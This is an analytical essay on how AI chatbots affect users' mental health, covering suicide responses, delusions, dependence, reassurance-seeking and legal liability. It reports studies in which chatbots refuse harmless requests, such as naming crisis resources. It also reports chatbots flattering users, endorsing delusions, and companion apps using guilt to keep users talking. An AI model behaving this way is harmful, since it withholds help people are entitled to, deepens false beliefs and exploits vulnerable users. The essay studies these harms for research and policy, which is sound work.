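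Chatbots were sometimes too cautious about suicide and sometimes not cautious enough. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), ChatGPT would not name good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, and Gemini would not say how many Americans die by suicide each year. Yet ChatGPT and Claude gave some answers that could help people harm themselves.

Products sold for mental health did no better. Elbarbary and colleagues report a test of 29 commercial chatbots in which none responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. They also cite a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 3%, or about 30 people, said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey relied on self-reports and could not include anyone who had died.

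More recent models do much better at the first step. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each conversation began with an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts, and in 99.7% of them the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply. The criticism that chatbots ignore such statements is therefore out of date, at least for explicit ones.

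The chatbots differed greatly in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. In the script, the user refused up to ten times, and the researchers counted the refusals before the chatbot stopped recommending help. The average ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When a user told Claude Opus 5 that they would rather keep talking to it, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked whether the user was safe but did not mention outside help again in that reply.

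It is hard to say which chatbot did better. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a user refused help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help, but after the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. A good counsellor would probably ask why the person did not want to call anyone, since the reason might be cost, shame or a bad experience in hospital. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked about such reasons.

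Nepal and colleagues also compared five chatbots with their previous versions, and in every case the newer version gave up sooner. The newer versions are not necessarily more dangerous, because someone who reads the same telephone number ten times may close the app. A more worrying finding is that the chatbots that gave up soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions and filters that consumer apps may add, so those apps may reply differently.

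*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used a less rigid script, with an LLM playing a suicidal teenage girl. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both asked about suicidal intent in their first reply, but the rate of high-intensity harm was still 8% to 12% for Claude and 10% to 23% for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro once called the girl's wish to escape through death a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions.

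### Delusions

A delusion is a fixed false belief, and clinical guidelines tell therapists not to play along with one. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model replied appropriately to delusional messages only about 45% of the time. One message came from a client who believed she was dead and wondered why people were treating her normally. Noni, a chatbot on the support website 7 Cups, replied, "It seems like you're experiencing some difficult feelings after passing away."

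*DelusionEval* compares later models with the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o, on the same extracts. The original chatbot behaved in ways linked to delusions, such as endorsing a false belief, in 86.2% of the replies scored for this, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. But Moore and colleagues had chosen the extracts because the original replies were bad, and when they ran GPT-4o again it scored 50.3%. Their selection therefore explains about half of the apparent improvement. The rest is still a large improvement, but not every company achieved it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1% and a version of Grok 4.20 scored 70%.

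These models were also given conversations that an older chatbot had already steered in a bad direction, and some of them might never have let a conversation get that far. The test is realistic for a user whose chatbot changes models in the middle of a long conversation, but it probably exaggerates the danger for someone starting a new one.

Reports of people who became deluded while using chatbots suggest a feedback loop. Suppose a man types that he may have found a hidden pattern in the news. The chatbot calls this a remarkable insight and adds details. He mistakes the reply for a second opinion, although it mostly restates his own idea in better prose, and returns with a bolder version. If the chatbot stores his theory in memory, later conversations start from there. He may also be sleeping less and seeing fewer people, both of which increase the risk of psychosis.

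Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to no one*, add an explanation of why disclaimers often fail. Chatbots write as if they were people. In one exchange they reproduce, a chatbot that had got a calculation wrong said it had been "lazy and overconfident". A lonely user who senses a person but keeps reading that there is none may conclude that the person is being silenced, and then take "I am only an AI" as evidence of censorship. The argument is philosophical, but a company could test its prediction that disclaimers work worst on the most attached users.

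The evidence from cases is weak. Brosnahan and Lipińska cite a clinical report of one person's first psychosis after immersive chatbot use, a paper documenting 20 cases, and newspaper investigations. Some families have gone to court. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found seven articles devoted to "AI psychosis". Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users. The *DelusionEval* transcripts are better evidence because they record what the chatbots wrote, but they come from 18 people who took part because they had been harmed.

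Even a well-documented case rarely shows what caused the delusion. If 25 in every 100,000 adults have a first episode of psychosis each year, nearly 500 of every 100 million chatbot users would have one each week even if chatbots had no effect, and many would have been using a chatbot shortly before. The illness may also come first. Diel and colleagues note that people in the early stages of psychosis often put their strange experiences into a search engine, and they may now turn to a chatbot instead. When someone talks to ChatGPT all night, the lost sleep may be a cause of the illness or a symptom of it.

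Researchers cannot ethically try to make people psychotic, but they could study the effects of changes that companies make anyway. A company might switch all its users on a known date from a model that often endorses delusions to one that rarely does. If the older model was causing illness, psychiatric admissions among heavy users should then fall. To test this, the company would have to let independent researchers link its usage records to hospital records, with users' consent.

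### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis. Brosnahan and Lipińska report its estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania. Diel and colleagues give about 0.15% for severe distress that includes suicidal thoughts and delusions. Among a billion weekly users, that would be 700,000 and 1.5 million people, respectively. The estimates date from 2025, and the models and users have changed since.

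These percentages are based on conversations that OpenAI's software flags, so they do not measure harm. A flag is not a diagnosis, and the distress may have begun long before the chat. About 5.2% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide, according to figures cited by Elbarbary and colleagues, so any product this popular will reach many of them. At this scale, even a small error rate affects many people. If a chatbot replied well to 99% of a million people in crisis, it would still fail 10,000 of them.

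### What rate of harm would settle the dispute

Nobody knows how often these failures harm people. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles on harm to mental health. Of the 29 that studied people using chatbots for support, or the replies they might get, 18 relied on invented messages or standard tests. Only two examined conversations between patients and chatbots. A user may ignore a bad reply or act on it, and the reviewers found no research that measured how such replies affect users' mental health. One survey suggested that regular users rarely see harmful content. The reviewers deliberately excluded benefits, so their review cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

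The rate for human therapy is uncertain too. Steenstra and Bickmore cite estimates that between 3% and more than 50% of clients have unwanted effects. The range is wide because researchers define these effects differently, and because therapy sometimes causes distress on purpose. A client who cries after talking about her childhood may be making progress. A fair comparison would therefore count events that nobody intends, such as suicide attempts, psychiatric admissions and lasting deterioration, and count them the same way for every group.

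Suppose that, among people with similar depression, 10 in 1,000 attempt suicide within a year if they get no care and 6 in 1,000 if they see a therapist. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a chatbot's results could be judged against both no care and a therapist.

| Attempts per 1,000 chatbot users | What would follow |
|---|---|
| More than 10 | The chatbot is more dangerous than no care, and the shortage of therapists cannot justify it. |
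| Between 6 and 10 | It is safer than no care for people who cannot see a therapist, but it should not replace one. |
| 6 or fewer | It is at least as safe as a therapist, so objections to it need grounds other than this danger. |

The first result should persuade people who judge chatbots by their outcomes to oppose this one. The last result would not affect Weizenbaum's argument from principle or the demand for answerability.

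Existing trials are far too small to tell these results apart. Even if none of the 106 people given Therabot had attempted suicide, the true rate could have been as high as 28 in 1,000. A trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 in 1,000, and even more to produce separate results for people with psychosis or bipolar disorder.

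## When reliance on a chatbot becomes harmful dependence

People who confide in a chatbot can gradually come to need it. This risk applies to far more of them than suicide or delusion, which affect only a minority. Critics often compare this need to addiction, while many users say they have found something that helps. Each view can be right about some people, because someone can use a chatbot heavily, rely on it or grow fond of it without coming to harm.

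### Use, reliance, attachment and dependence

Researchers have not agreed on terms for problematic AI use. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies on the subject and found that writers often treat "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" as synonyms. One study presented as research on reliance examined emotional bonds, and another examined students who cheat.

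| Term | Meaning | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Time spent or messages sent | Software logs, screenshots, donated chat histories |
| Reliance | Turning to the chatbot for help with things that matter | Ratings of how far someone acts on its advice or wants to bring it her problems |
| Attachment | A bond with a partner who seems safe and dependable, so that parting hurts | Ratings of sadness when a conversation ends |
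| Dependence | Reliance that a person finds hard to reduce and that harms or displaces other parts of her life | Questionnaires about compulsive use and its consequences |

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a patient whose use of ChatGPT was closer to dependence than heavy use or reliance alone. She was in her mid-20s and had anxiety and depression, but had done well at work and with friends. She began asking ChatGPT to write her emails, explain what people had meant, make her decisions and predict the future, and she grew increasingly uncomfortable doing these things herself. By contrast, a novelist who edits with ChatGPT for five hours a day may feel nothing when she closes it, and someone with diabetes relies completely on insulin without feeling any bond with it.

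*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the largest early study, used separate questionnaires for "emotional dependence" and "problematic use". The first measures distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot, so a contented but attached user could score highly on it. The second measures compulsive use that does damage, which is closer to what most people mean by dependence. After a week of the study, participants averaged 1.45 on the first and 1.20 on the second, where 1 is the lowest possible score. Hardly anyone was seriously dependent, so the findings mostly concern small differences near the bottom of the scale.

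### How comfort may turn into a habit

People tend to become attached to someone who seems safe and reliable, and a chatbot can seem more reliable than any friend. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that a chatbot is available at any hour for little or no money, and that users need not worry about annoying it. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) also found that people in Reddit discussions valued confiding in something they owed nothing in return.

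Many users come to rely on chatbots for emotional support without deciding to. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose assistants this way. It drew on interviews and focus groups held over six months, and on diaries that eight participants kept for four weeks. Most participants had started by using the assistants for work, study or planning, and gradually began to discuss their relationships and moods. One could not remember how this change began and noticed it only when a conversation upset her more than she expected.

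Each visit also brings relief, which encourages the next one. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, people felt less lonely right after using a companion chatbot each day for a week, and the improvement matched that from talking to another person. This relief is a benefit, but it can also get someone into the habit of opening the app whenever she feels lonely, before she considers calling anyone.

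Chatbots that agree by default can make talking to other people seem harder. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 592 people discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem (*d* = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (*d* = 0.26), than those who got the neutral one. When another 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose it because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them, not because they thought its advice was better.

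The evidence that memory is a fourth cause is weaker than one might expect, given that a chatbot is harder to replace if it remembers a user's divorce. Ibrahim and colleagues wiped the chat history after every conversation, and users still felt more understood as the weeks passed. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly gave users a chatbot with or without memory and found few differences over a month. Memory may matter more after two years, when a user would lose much more by switching.

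Some companies also make it awkward to end a conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six major companion apps in which five responded to a user's goodbye with manipulation, such as guilt, hints of what the user would miss, or a character pretending to hold the user back. These tactics kept people talking longer. General-purpose assistants are less dramatic, but they often end a reply with another question. One of Vecchione's participants said, "I actually had to tell it to shut up once."

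### When reassurance feeds anxiety

A chatbot can strengthen an anxious habit even if everything it writes is true. Suppose a woman whose sister has not answered her for two days rates her anxiety at 8 out of 10. She asks a chatbot whether her sister is angry, reads that people often take a few days to reply, and her rating drops to 3. Her anxiety might have fallen to 3 within an hour anyway, but she does not find that out and learns instead that asking works. That evening she remembers that her sister always answers their mother, so the chatbot's answer no longer seems to apply, and she asks again.

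Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which an action becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. The relief is real each time, but the woman gets less practice at tolerating doubt and becomes quicker to treat it as an emergency.

Harmful dependence is clearest in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have frightening intrusive thoughts and perform rituals to relieve the fear. USC's *Too Helpful to Help* explains that performing a ritual makes the disorder worse because it reinforces the belief that the thought was dangerous, and that asking for reassurance is a particularly common ritual. The standard treatment, exposure and response prevention, has patients face what they fear without performing the ritual. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) argues that a chatbot may undermine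 this treatment because it will give reassurance whenever the patient asks.

Relatives also give reassurance, but eventually they point out that they have already answered the question. A search engine returns much the same page each time, whereas an LLM writes a new answer that fits the latest version of the worry, which can feel like new evidence.

Barkhuff's *Reassurance Robots* analysed 100 posts from an OCD forum on Reddit that mentioned AI or ChatGPT. People described rituals of asking the chatbot for reassurance, confessing to it and getting it to make decisions. In an interview with Crisis Now, the psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude said that chatbots seemed to be reinforcing anxious tendencies in patients at his Stanford clinic, and in some cases causing new symptoms. He and his colleague Ashley Golden think the underlying problem is avoidance, because asking a chatbot lets people escape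 uncertainty instead of learning to live with it.

This evidence comes from clinics, a case report and posts that Barkhuff selected because they mentioned AI. It shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is, and people with OCD sought reassurance long before chatbots. Still, the mechanism is well understood from other kinds of reassurance, so clinicians have good reason to ask anxious patients about it now. A trial would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one group of anxious people a chatbot that answers every time they repeat a worry, and another group a chatbot that answers once and then helps them wait. After a month, they could compare how often each group asks for reassurance.

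### What a few weeks of chatting does

Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. People who spent more time chatting ended the study lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use.

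Newspapers and later papers often repeat the finding that participants who chatted for longer were lonelier, but it does not come from the randomised part of the study. Nobody assigned participants to chat for longer, so those who did may have been going to feel lonelier that month anyway. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across the whole study, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this.

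The results based on random assignment are surprising. With time spent using the chatbot held constant, people given personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but scored lower on emotional dependence. Users of either voice also scored lower on dependence than people who typed. However, the expressive voice led people to talk for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes of typing. The comparison is therefore flawed if a voice creates dependence partly by keeping people talking, because holding time constant hides that part of its effect.

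In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) paid 183 adults to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Among those who answered a final survey four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the Replika group had continued at all, compared with 62% of the word-game group. Replika was less habit-forming than the word games for these participants, who had not sought out a companion, but people who do seek one may respond differently.

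Kirk and colleagues trained a vector, a list of numbers that pushes an LLM towards seeking a relationship with its user. They added the vector to the model's internal state as it wrote, multiplied by a number, λ, that set its strength. At λ = −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, and at λ = +1 it was extremely warm and claimed experiences of its own. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths and had them talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

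The researchers proposed that dependence begins when wanting something separates from liking it, as when a smoker craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them. In the first session, participants found the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Yet people with the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. They also became keener to have an AI companion in future. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) and fell at the highest setting, probably because the chatbot had become creepy. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on this scale.

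Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and called this a signal of dependence forming. That label seems too strong. It depends only on the direction of the two trends, so even slight changes count, and the 23% includes people who used cold versions of the chatbot. Comparing the warm and cold versions is more useful. For every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. When people also talked about emotional subjects instead of politics, it was one in every 11.

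The warm versions made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. Four weeks of talking about feelings left people 0.06 standard deviations worse off than talking about politics. That difference is tiny, but it runs against the hope that daily emotional conversation with an ordinary LLM is good for people.

A chatbot could also harm relationships without reducing the time people spend on them. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 Americans either discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or use no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent just as much time with other people. They also felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives,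 and this accounted statistically for much of their lower satisfaction.

A few weeks of light use does not seem to make the average person lonelier, and the chatbot's manner has a small effect on how attached people become. We can learn much less from these studies about someone who talks to a companion for three hours a night, since even the heaviest user in Fang's study averaged 28 minutes a day.

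### Who becomes a heavy user

Heavy users look worse off in almost every survey. Ueda and colleagues found that people who had thought about suicide were far more likely to be heavy users. But unhappy people have more reason to seek comfort, and this alone can produce a large difference. In an imaginary population of 1,000 people, 300 are lonely and chatbots have no effect on anybody. If 20% of the lonely and 10% of the others become heavy users, 46% of the 130 heavy users will be lonely, compared with 28% of everyone else.

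*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) gives the best picture of how distressed people use a general-purpose assistant. The study collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who donated their ChatGPT histories and filled in a depression questionnaire. It compared the 195 people who had at least moderate symptoms with the other 571. An LLM sorted the conversations by subject, so the categories are rough.

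| Measure | Fewer symptoms | At least moderate symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations between 11 pm and 5 am | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Conversations about loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations seeking support, among those checked for it | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Health conversations in which ChatGPT suggested professional help | 16.0% | 16.9% |

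Even in the more depressed group, about 94% of conversations were not about mental health. The night-time figures are consistent with people turning to ChatGPT when nobody else is awake, but insomnia or shift work could also explain them. Participants reported their symptoms over the previous two weeks, but their chat histories went back much further, so Sehgal and colleagues cannot tell whether ChatGPT made anyone more or less depressed. After adjusting for subject and model, they found that ChatGPT was not reliably more sycophantic towards depressed users, though these users seem to bring it riskier conversations than other people do.

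Following the same people over time helps a little in telling whether chatbot use leads to distress or follows from it. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who used chatbots more for company later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using them did not predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn suspect that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, but they urge caution because the analyses were exploratory. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence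 did not predict worse mental health.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still use it intensively a year later, and more often for companionship. Those who were still heavily involved saw less of other people and had lower well-being. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, but was linked to it indirectly through what people were doing at the time of the second survey. Chatbot use, time with others and well-being were all measured at once in that survey, so the results cannot show whether a user withdrew from her friends because of the chatbot or turned to it after they moved away. Nearly two-thirds of the original users are also missing from the second survey.

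Distress probably leads to heavy chatbot use more than heavy use causes distress, though heavy use probably does add to some users' distress. This matters for deciding who has done wrong, but it does little to excuse a company. If lonely and depressed people are the most likely to choose its chatbot, the chatbot's warmest features will reach the people most likely to become dependent on them.

### Therapy ends and subscriptions renew

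Therapists plan for their clients to leave, whereas subscriptions reward a company for keeping its users. The moral argument from this contrast goes:

1. Someone who offers care should aim at the other person's good, which usually includes needing less care.
2. A company that lives on subscriptions earns more if its users go on needing it.
3. It will therefore tend to design its chatbot to keep them.
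4. To keep a distressed person coming back for the sake of revenue is to use her distress against her.

Whether a chatbot company profits from heavy use depends on how it makes money. Under a flat monthly fee, the company gains when a user renews, but each extra hour of conversation raises its computing costs. Its most profitable customer therefore pays every month and rarely logs in. A chatbot funded by advertising earns more from longer conversations, so its incentives are worse. Therapists face a similar temptation, since most private ones charge by the session and lose income when a client recovers.

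Therapists with that temptation don't usually wrong their clients, because their ethics code and licensing boards restrain them. Companies mostly lack such restraints. The third step is therefore a prediction about how companies with a motive and few restraints will behave, and companies could prove it wrong. A company would have a good reply if it published how many users had left because they felt better and paid its managers according to that number.

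The goodbye messages are the best evidence for the third step, because they have no other obvious purpose. The evidence about general-purpose assistants is more ambiguous, because a closing question may be meant to keep someone talking or just to be polite. Only the company's internal tests would show which.

### What makes reliance wrong

People rely on insulin, glasses, friends and weekly therapy for decades, and nobody thinks this alone wrongs them. A defender of chatbots can fairly ask why software should be different. To answer, a critic has to identify something that harmful dependence has and these examples lack.

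Dependence on a chatbot may be harmful when it causes someone to lose an ability. Insulin replaces something the body has stopped making, whereas Armstrong's patient could write emails before she had ChatGPT. Dagnino and colleagues report converging evidence that people who hand their thinking over to AI lose some skill at the task and do worse when the AI is unavailable. Most of the studies they reviewed surveyed people at a single point in time, and more than half used students, so it is uncertain how far this extends to coping with sadness. Losing an ability is also sometimes a fair trade, and few people mind being worse at long division. Being able to tolerate a worry or settle a quarrel matters more, because no one can hand every worry or quarrel over to a chatbot.

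Displacing relationships seems worse, though a new marriage can also displace old friendships. People fear that the chatbot will replace company without providing what company provides. Most of Vecchione's participants used it to fill gaps, such as when a therapist was unavailable or a worry was too small to trouble a friend with. Someone who uses it this way has not lost any company. The fear applies to people who had friends and let them go, and there is still little evidence that chatbots cause this.

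Vecchione and colleagues emphasize exploitation most, describing a "structurally unfair tradeoff". People turn to LLMs because therapy costs too much, the wait is too long or they do not want to burden their friends. These users notice that the chatbot flatters them, that they are using it too much and that their secrets have little legal protection, but they continue because stopping would leave them with no support. The company gains from their continued use and owes them none of a therapist's duties. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that a company cannot treat continued use as acceptance of its terms.

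People who value choice can rightly say that every real choice has limits and that these users are better off with the chatbot than without it, but the users may still be treated unfairly. If a traveller lost in the desert pays her life savings for a bottle of water, she has made a sensible choice and saved her life, but the seller has still taken advantage of her. Abu Ghanem and Greenbaum's standard compares a chatbot with whatever the patient would otherwise get, so it can show that the chatbot is better than nothing but not that its terms are fair.

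The argument supports chatbots that let people leave, disagree with them when a friend would, and keep what they say private. It does not support a ban, which would take away support that people need. The argument depends on the claim that companies optimise their products for engagement. Vecchione and colleagues base this claim on other research and on the impressions of 18 users, who could not see how engineers had trained the models.

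The company's power to withdraw the chatbot may also wrong the user. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree when someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if he never does. A woman whose only confidant is a chatbot is in that position, because the company can change its character, raise its price or delete it without asking her. People who need insulin would be in the same position if governments did not license the makers and watch for shortages. The supply of chatbots is not secure at present, but if it were, heavy reliance on a good one might be harmless.

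One of these candidates can be present without the others. An honest charity could offer a chatbot that exploits nobody but still leaves its users unable to make decisions. A companion app could manipulate a man when he says goodbye, even if he keeps all his friends. Exploitation is the easiest of the four to blame on a company, because nobody has to prove that the user got worse.

### When companies take the chatbot away

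In February 2023, Luka, the company behind Replika, switched off erotic role-play without warning, soon after Italy's data protection authority had ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Many users had paid for a romantic partner and found that the character now changed the subject when conversations turned sexual. Some described the change as a bereavement, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. The change also protected users who had been receiving unwanted sexual messages from Replika. In March, Luka restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before February.

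Woebot's maker closed its app on 30 June 2025, after telling users in advance. About 1.5 million people had used it. The founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements. Unlike Replika, Woebot taught cognitive behavioural therapy exercises that users could continue on paper. But interviews described in *TherapyProbe* show that Woebot users form bonds with the app too.

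OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After an outcry, it restored the old model for paying users within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In late January 2026, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share amounted to hundreds of thousands of people.

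One of Vecchione's participants had spent months building a romantic companion in ChatGPT. He knew she was not real, but said his heart rate still rose when they talked. When he cut down from several hours at a time, he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal". OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, which he felt had "lobotomized" her, because she began refusing subjects they used to discuss freely. He tried to recreate her on another platform but got "a xerox of a Xerox".

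Therapists also retire, fall ill and move away, and the American Psychological Association's code requires them to plan for such interruptions as well as for the ordinary end of treatment. A therapist who is retiring would normally tell her clients months ahead, spend some sessions on what the ending means to them and suggest a colleague. Luka gave no notice. OpenAI gave none the first time and about two weeks the second time. Woebot's maker came closest by giving notice of the closure, but that is still far less than the ending a therapist would plan.

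OpenAI had a strong reason to retire GPT-4o, which had done far worse than its successor GPT-5.4 with the deluded users in *DelusionEval*. Keeping it available for the people who loved it would also have exposed others to a model that might reinforce their delusions. A doctor who learns that a drug is dangerous has to stop prescribing it too, but if stopping suddenly would also be dangerous, she lowers the dose in stages and sees the patient more often. Similarly, OpenAI could have moved its most attached users to the new model gradually, told them plainly what would change and offered them a person to talk to.

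How much a company owes its users probably depends on how far it encouraged the bond. Luka sells a relationship, so it should expect users to grieve when they lose it. OpenAI can say it sold an assistant, but it chose how warm to make GPT-4o, and after August 2025 it knew that some users were attached to the model. The planned ending that Tavory proposes would cost either company little compared with building the chatbot. But if looking after attached users makes every change expensive, a company may delay one that would make the chatbot safer.

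### Limits, tapering and referral

Daily limits are the simplest remedy, and some laws now require chatbots to remind users to take breaks. A one-hour limit would not have restricted anyone in Fang's study on an average day. It would restrict some of Vecchione's participants, whose diaries record sessions of up to four hours, but it might also cut someone off at three in the morning when she has nowhere else to turn. Users could also get around the limit by switching to another company's app. Time is also the wrong measure for reassurance-seeking, as Zaboski and colleagues point out, because a person can ask 40 times in ten minutes whether she left the stove on.

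According to A11y Paradise's *Reassurance Robot*, Barkhuff wants chatbots to notice repeated requests for reassurance, or to pause very long conversations. Noticing repetition suits the mechanism of dependence better than limiting conversation length does. When a user asks the same question a third time, the chatbot could point out the repetition and ask what it would be like to leave the question open until tomorrow. This requires memory of earlier conversations, so users who delete their history for privacy would lose the protection. A person with OCD could also rephrase the question until the chatbot gave reassurance.

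Making the chatbot less warm may be a better remedy than either. Participants in Kirk's study liked the cold versions more as the month went on and found them just as helpful as the warm ones. However, 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version at the end felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% for the others. A chatbot slightly cooler than today's typical model might reduce attachment with few drawbacks. Companies could test this in a month, though the versions that users like best on the first day would not perform best.

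Tapering means the chatbot does a little less each week. For the first month it might suggest what to write to an angry sister, then ask the user for a draft, and later wait to hear how it went. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (Liu and Ishfaq, 2026) explored this kind of design with 17 Americans aged 18 to 25 who had mild or moderate symptoms. Participants imagined chatbots that would help them rehearse a difficult conversation or find words and evidence to show someone close to them. One wanted advice on how to back out if the conversation went badly. The scenarios specified that the chatbot was meant to help participants need it less or reach other people, so the participants' ideas are useful to designers but are poor evidence that users would choose such a product.

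Referring people to professional help works only if that help is available. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT suggested professional help about equally often to people with and without marked depression. They suggest that ChatGPT could look for patterns across a user's history, such as a month of late-night conversations about loneliness, and respond more firmly. But it should not try to diagnose people from how they write. Given one depressed and one non-depressed person, the study's best model would correctly identify which was which 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. About two-thirds of the people it flagged did not have marked symptoms, and it missed half of those who did.

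### The study that is missing

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to become dependent, but they could recruit people who already confide in a chatbot several times a week and randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would keep its usual chatbot. The second would use the same model, modified to be less warm, ask no questions that prolong a conversation and not agree automatically. People in the third group would use the modified model, gradually reduce their use and get help finding other support. All three groups would have the same emergency cover, and the study would last at least two years.

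The researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups at the end of the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them, or about 2,350 in each at the start if a third dropped out. They should ask both the participants and their friends and relatives about the participants' social lives. Once a year, they should also ask everyone who can do so safely to stop using the chatbot for a week. If a participant is restless for three days and then fine, she had a habit. If her depression returns, the chatbot may have been treating it, and her reliance looks more like a patient's reliance on a medicine. If she can no longer make decisions or ring a friend, she has lost an ability she used to have.

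If, after two years, the people with the usual chatbot had as many friends as the others, coped as well in the week without it and were no more depressed, little would support the fear that ordinary designs make people dependent. Critics would then have to base their case on exploitation and the company's power to withdraw the chatbot. If the people with the usual chatbot had fewer friends and coped worse, companies could no longer say that heavy users were simply lonely to begin with, because the chatbots would have been assigned at random.

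## Who is held responsible by courts, legislatures and regulators

Courts and regulators have to act before anyone has run the long trials that would show how often chatbots harm people. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, several American states have restricted AI therapy, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is working out what evidence to require for therapy chatbots. A court can order a company to pay without settling the philosophical question of whether anyone deserves blame for what a learning machine does.

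### Four kinds of claim

| Route | What the claimant must prove | How a company may answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed the user reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused an injury | It had no such duty, or could not have foreseen the harm |
| Product liability | A defective design or a missing warning caused the injury | A chatbot's words are not a product, or the user misused it |
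| Consumer protection | The company misled its customers or treated them unfairly | Its terms were accurate, or the claimant lost no money |
| Unlicensed practice | The company did work that needs a licence, or claimed a licence it lacked | It gave only general information, or the character was plainly fictional |

Negligence depends on what a reasonably careful company would have foreseen and done, which is close to the standard that Voinea and colleagues defend. Product liability can be easier for a family to prove, because a design may be defective even if the company was careful. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the family shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

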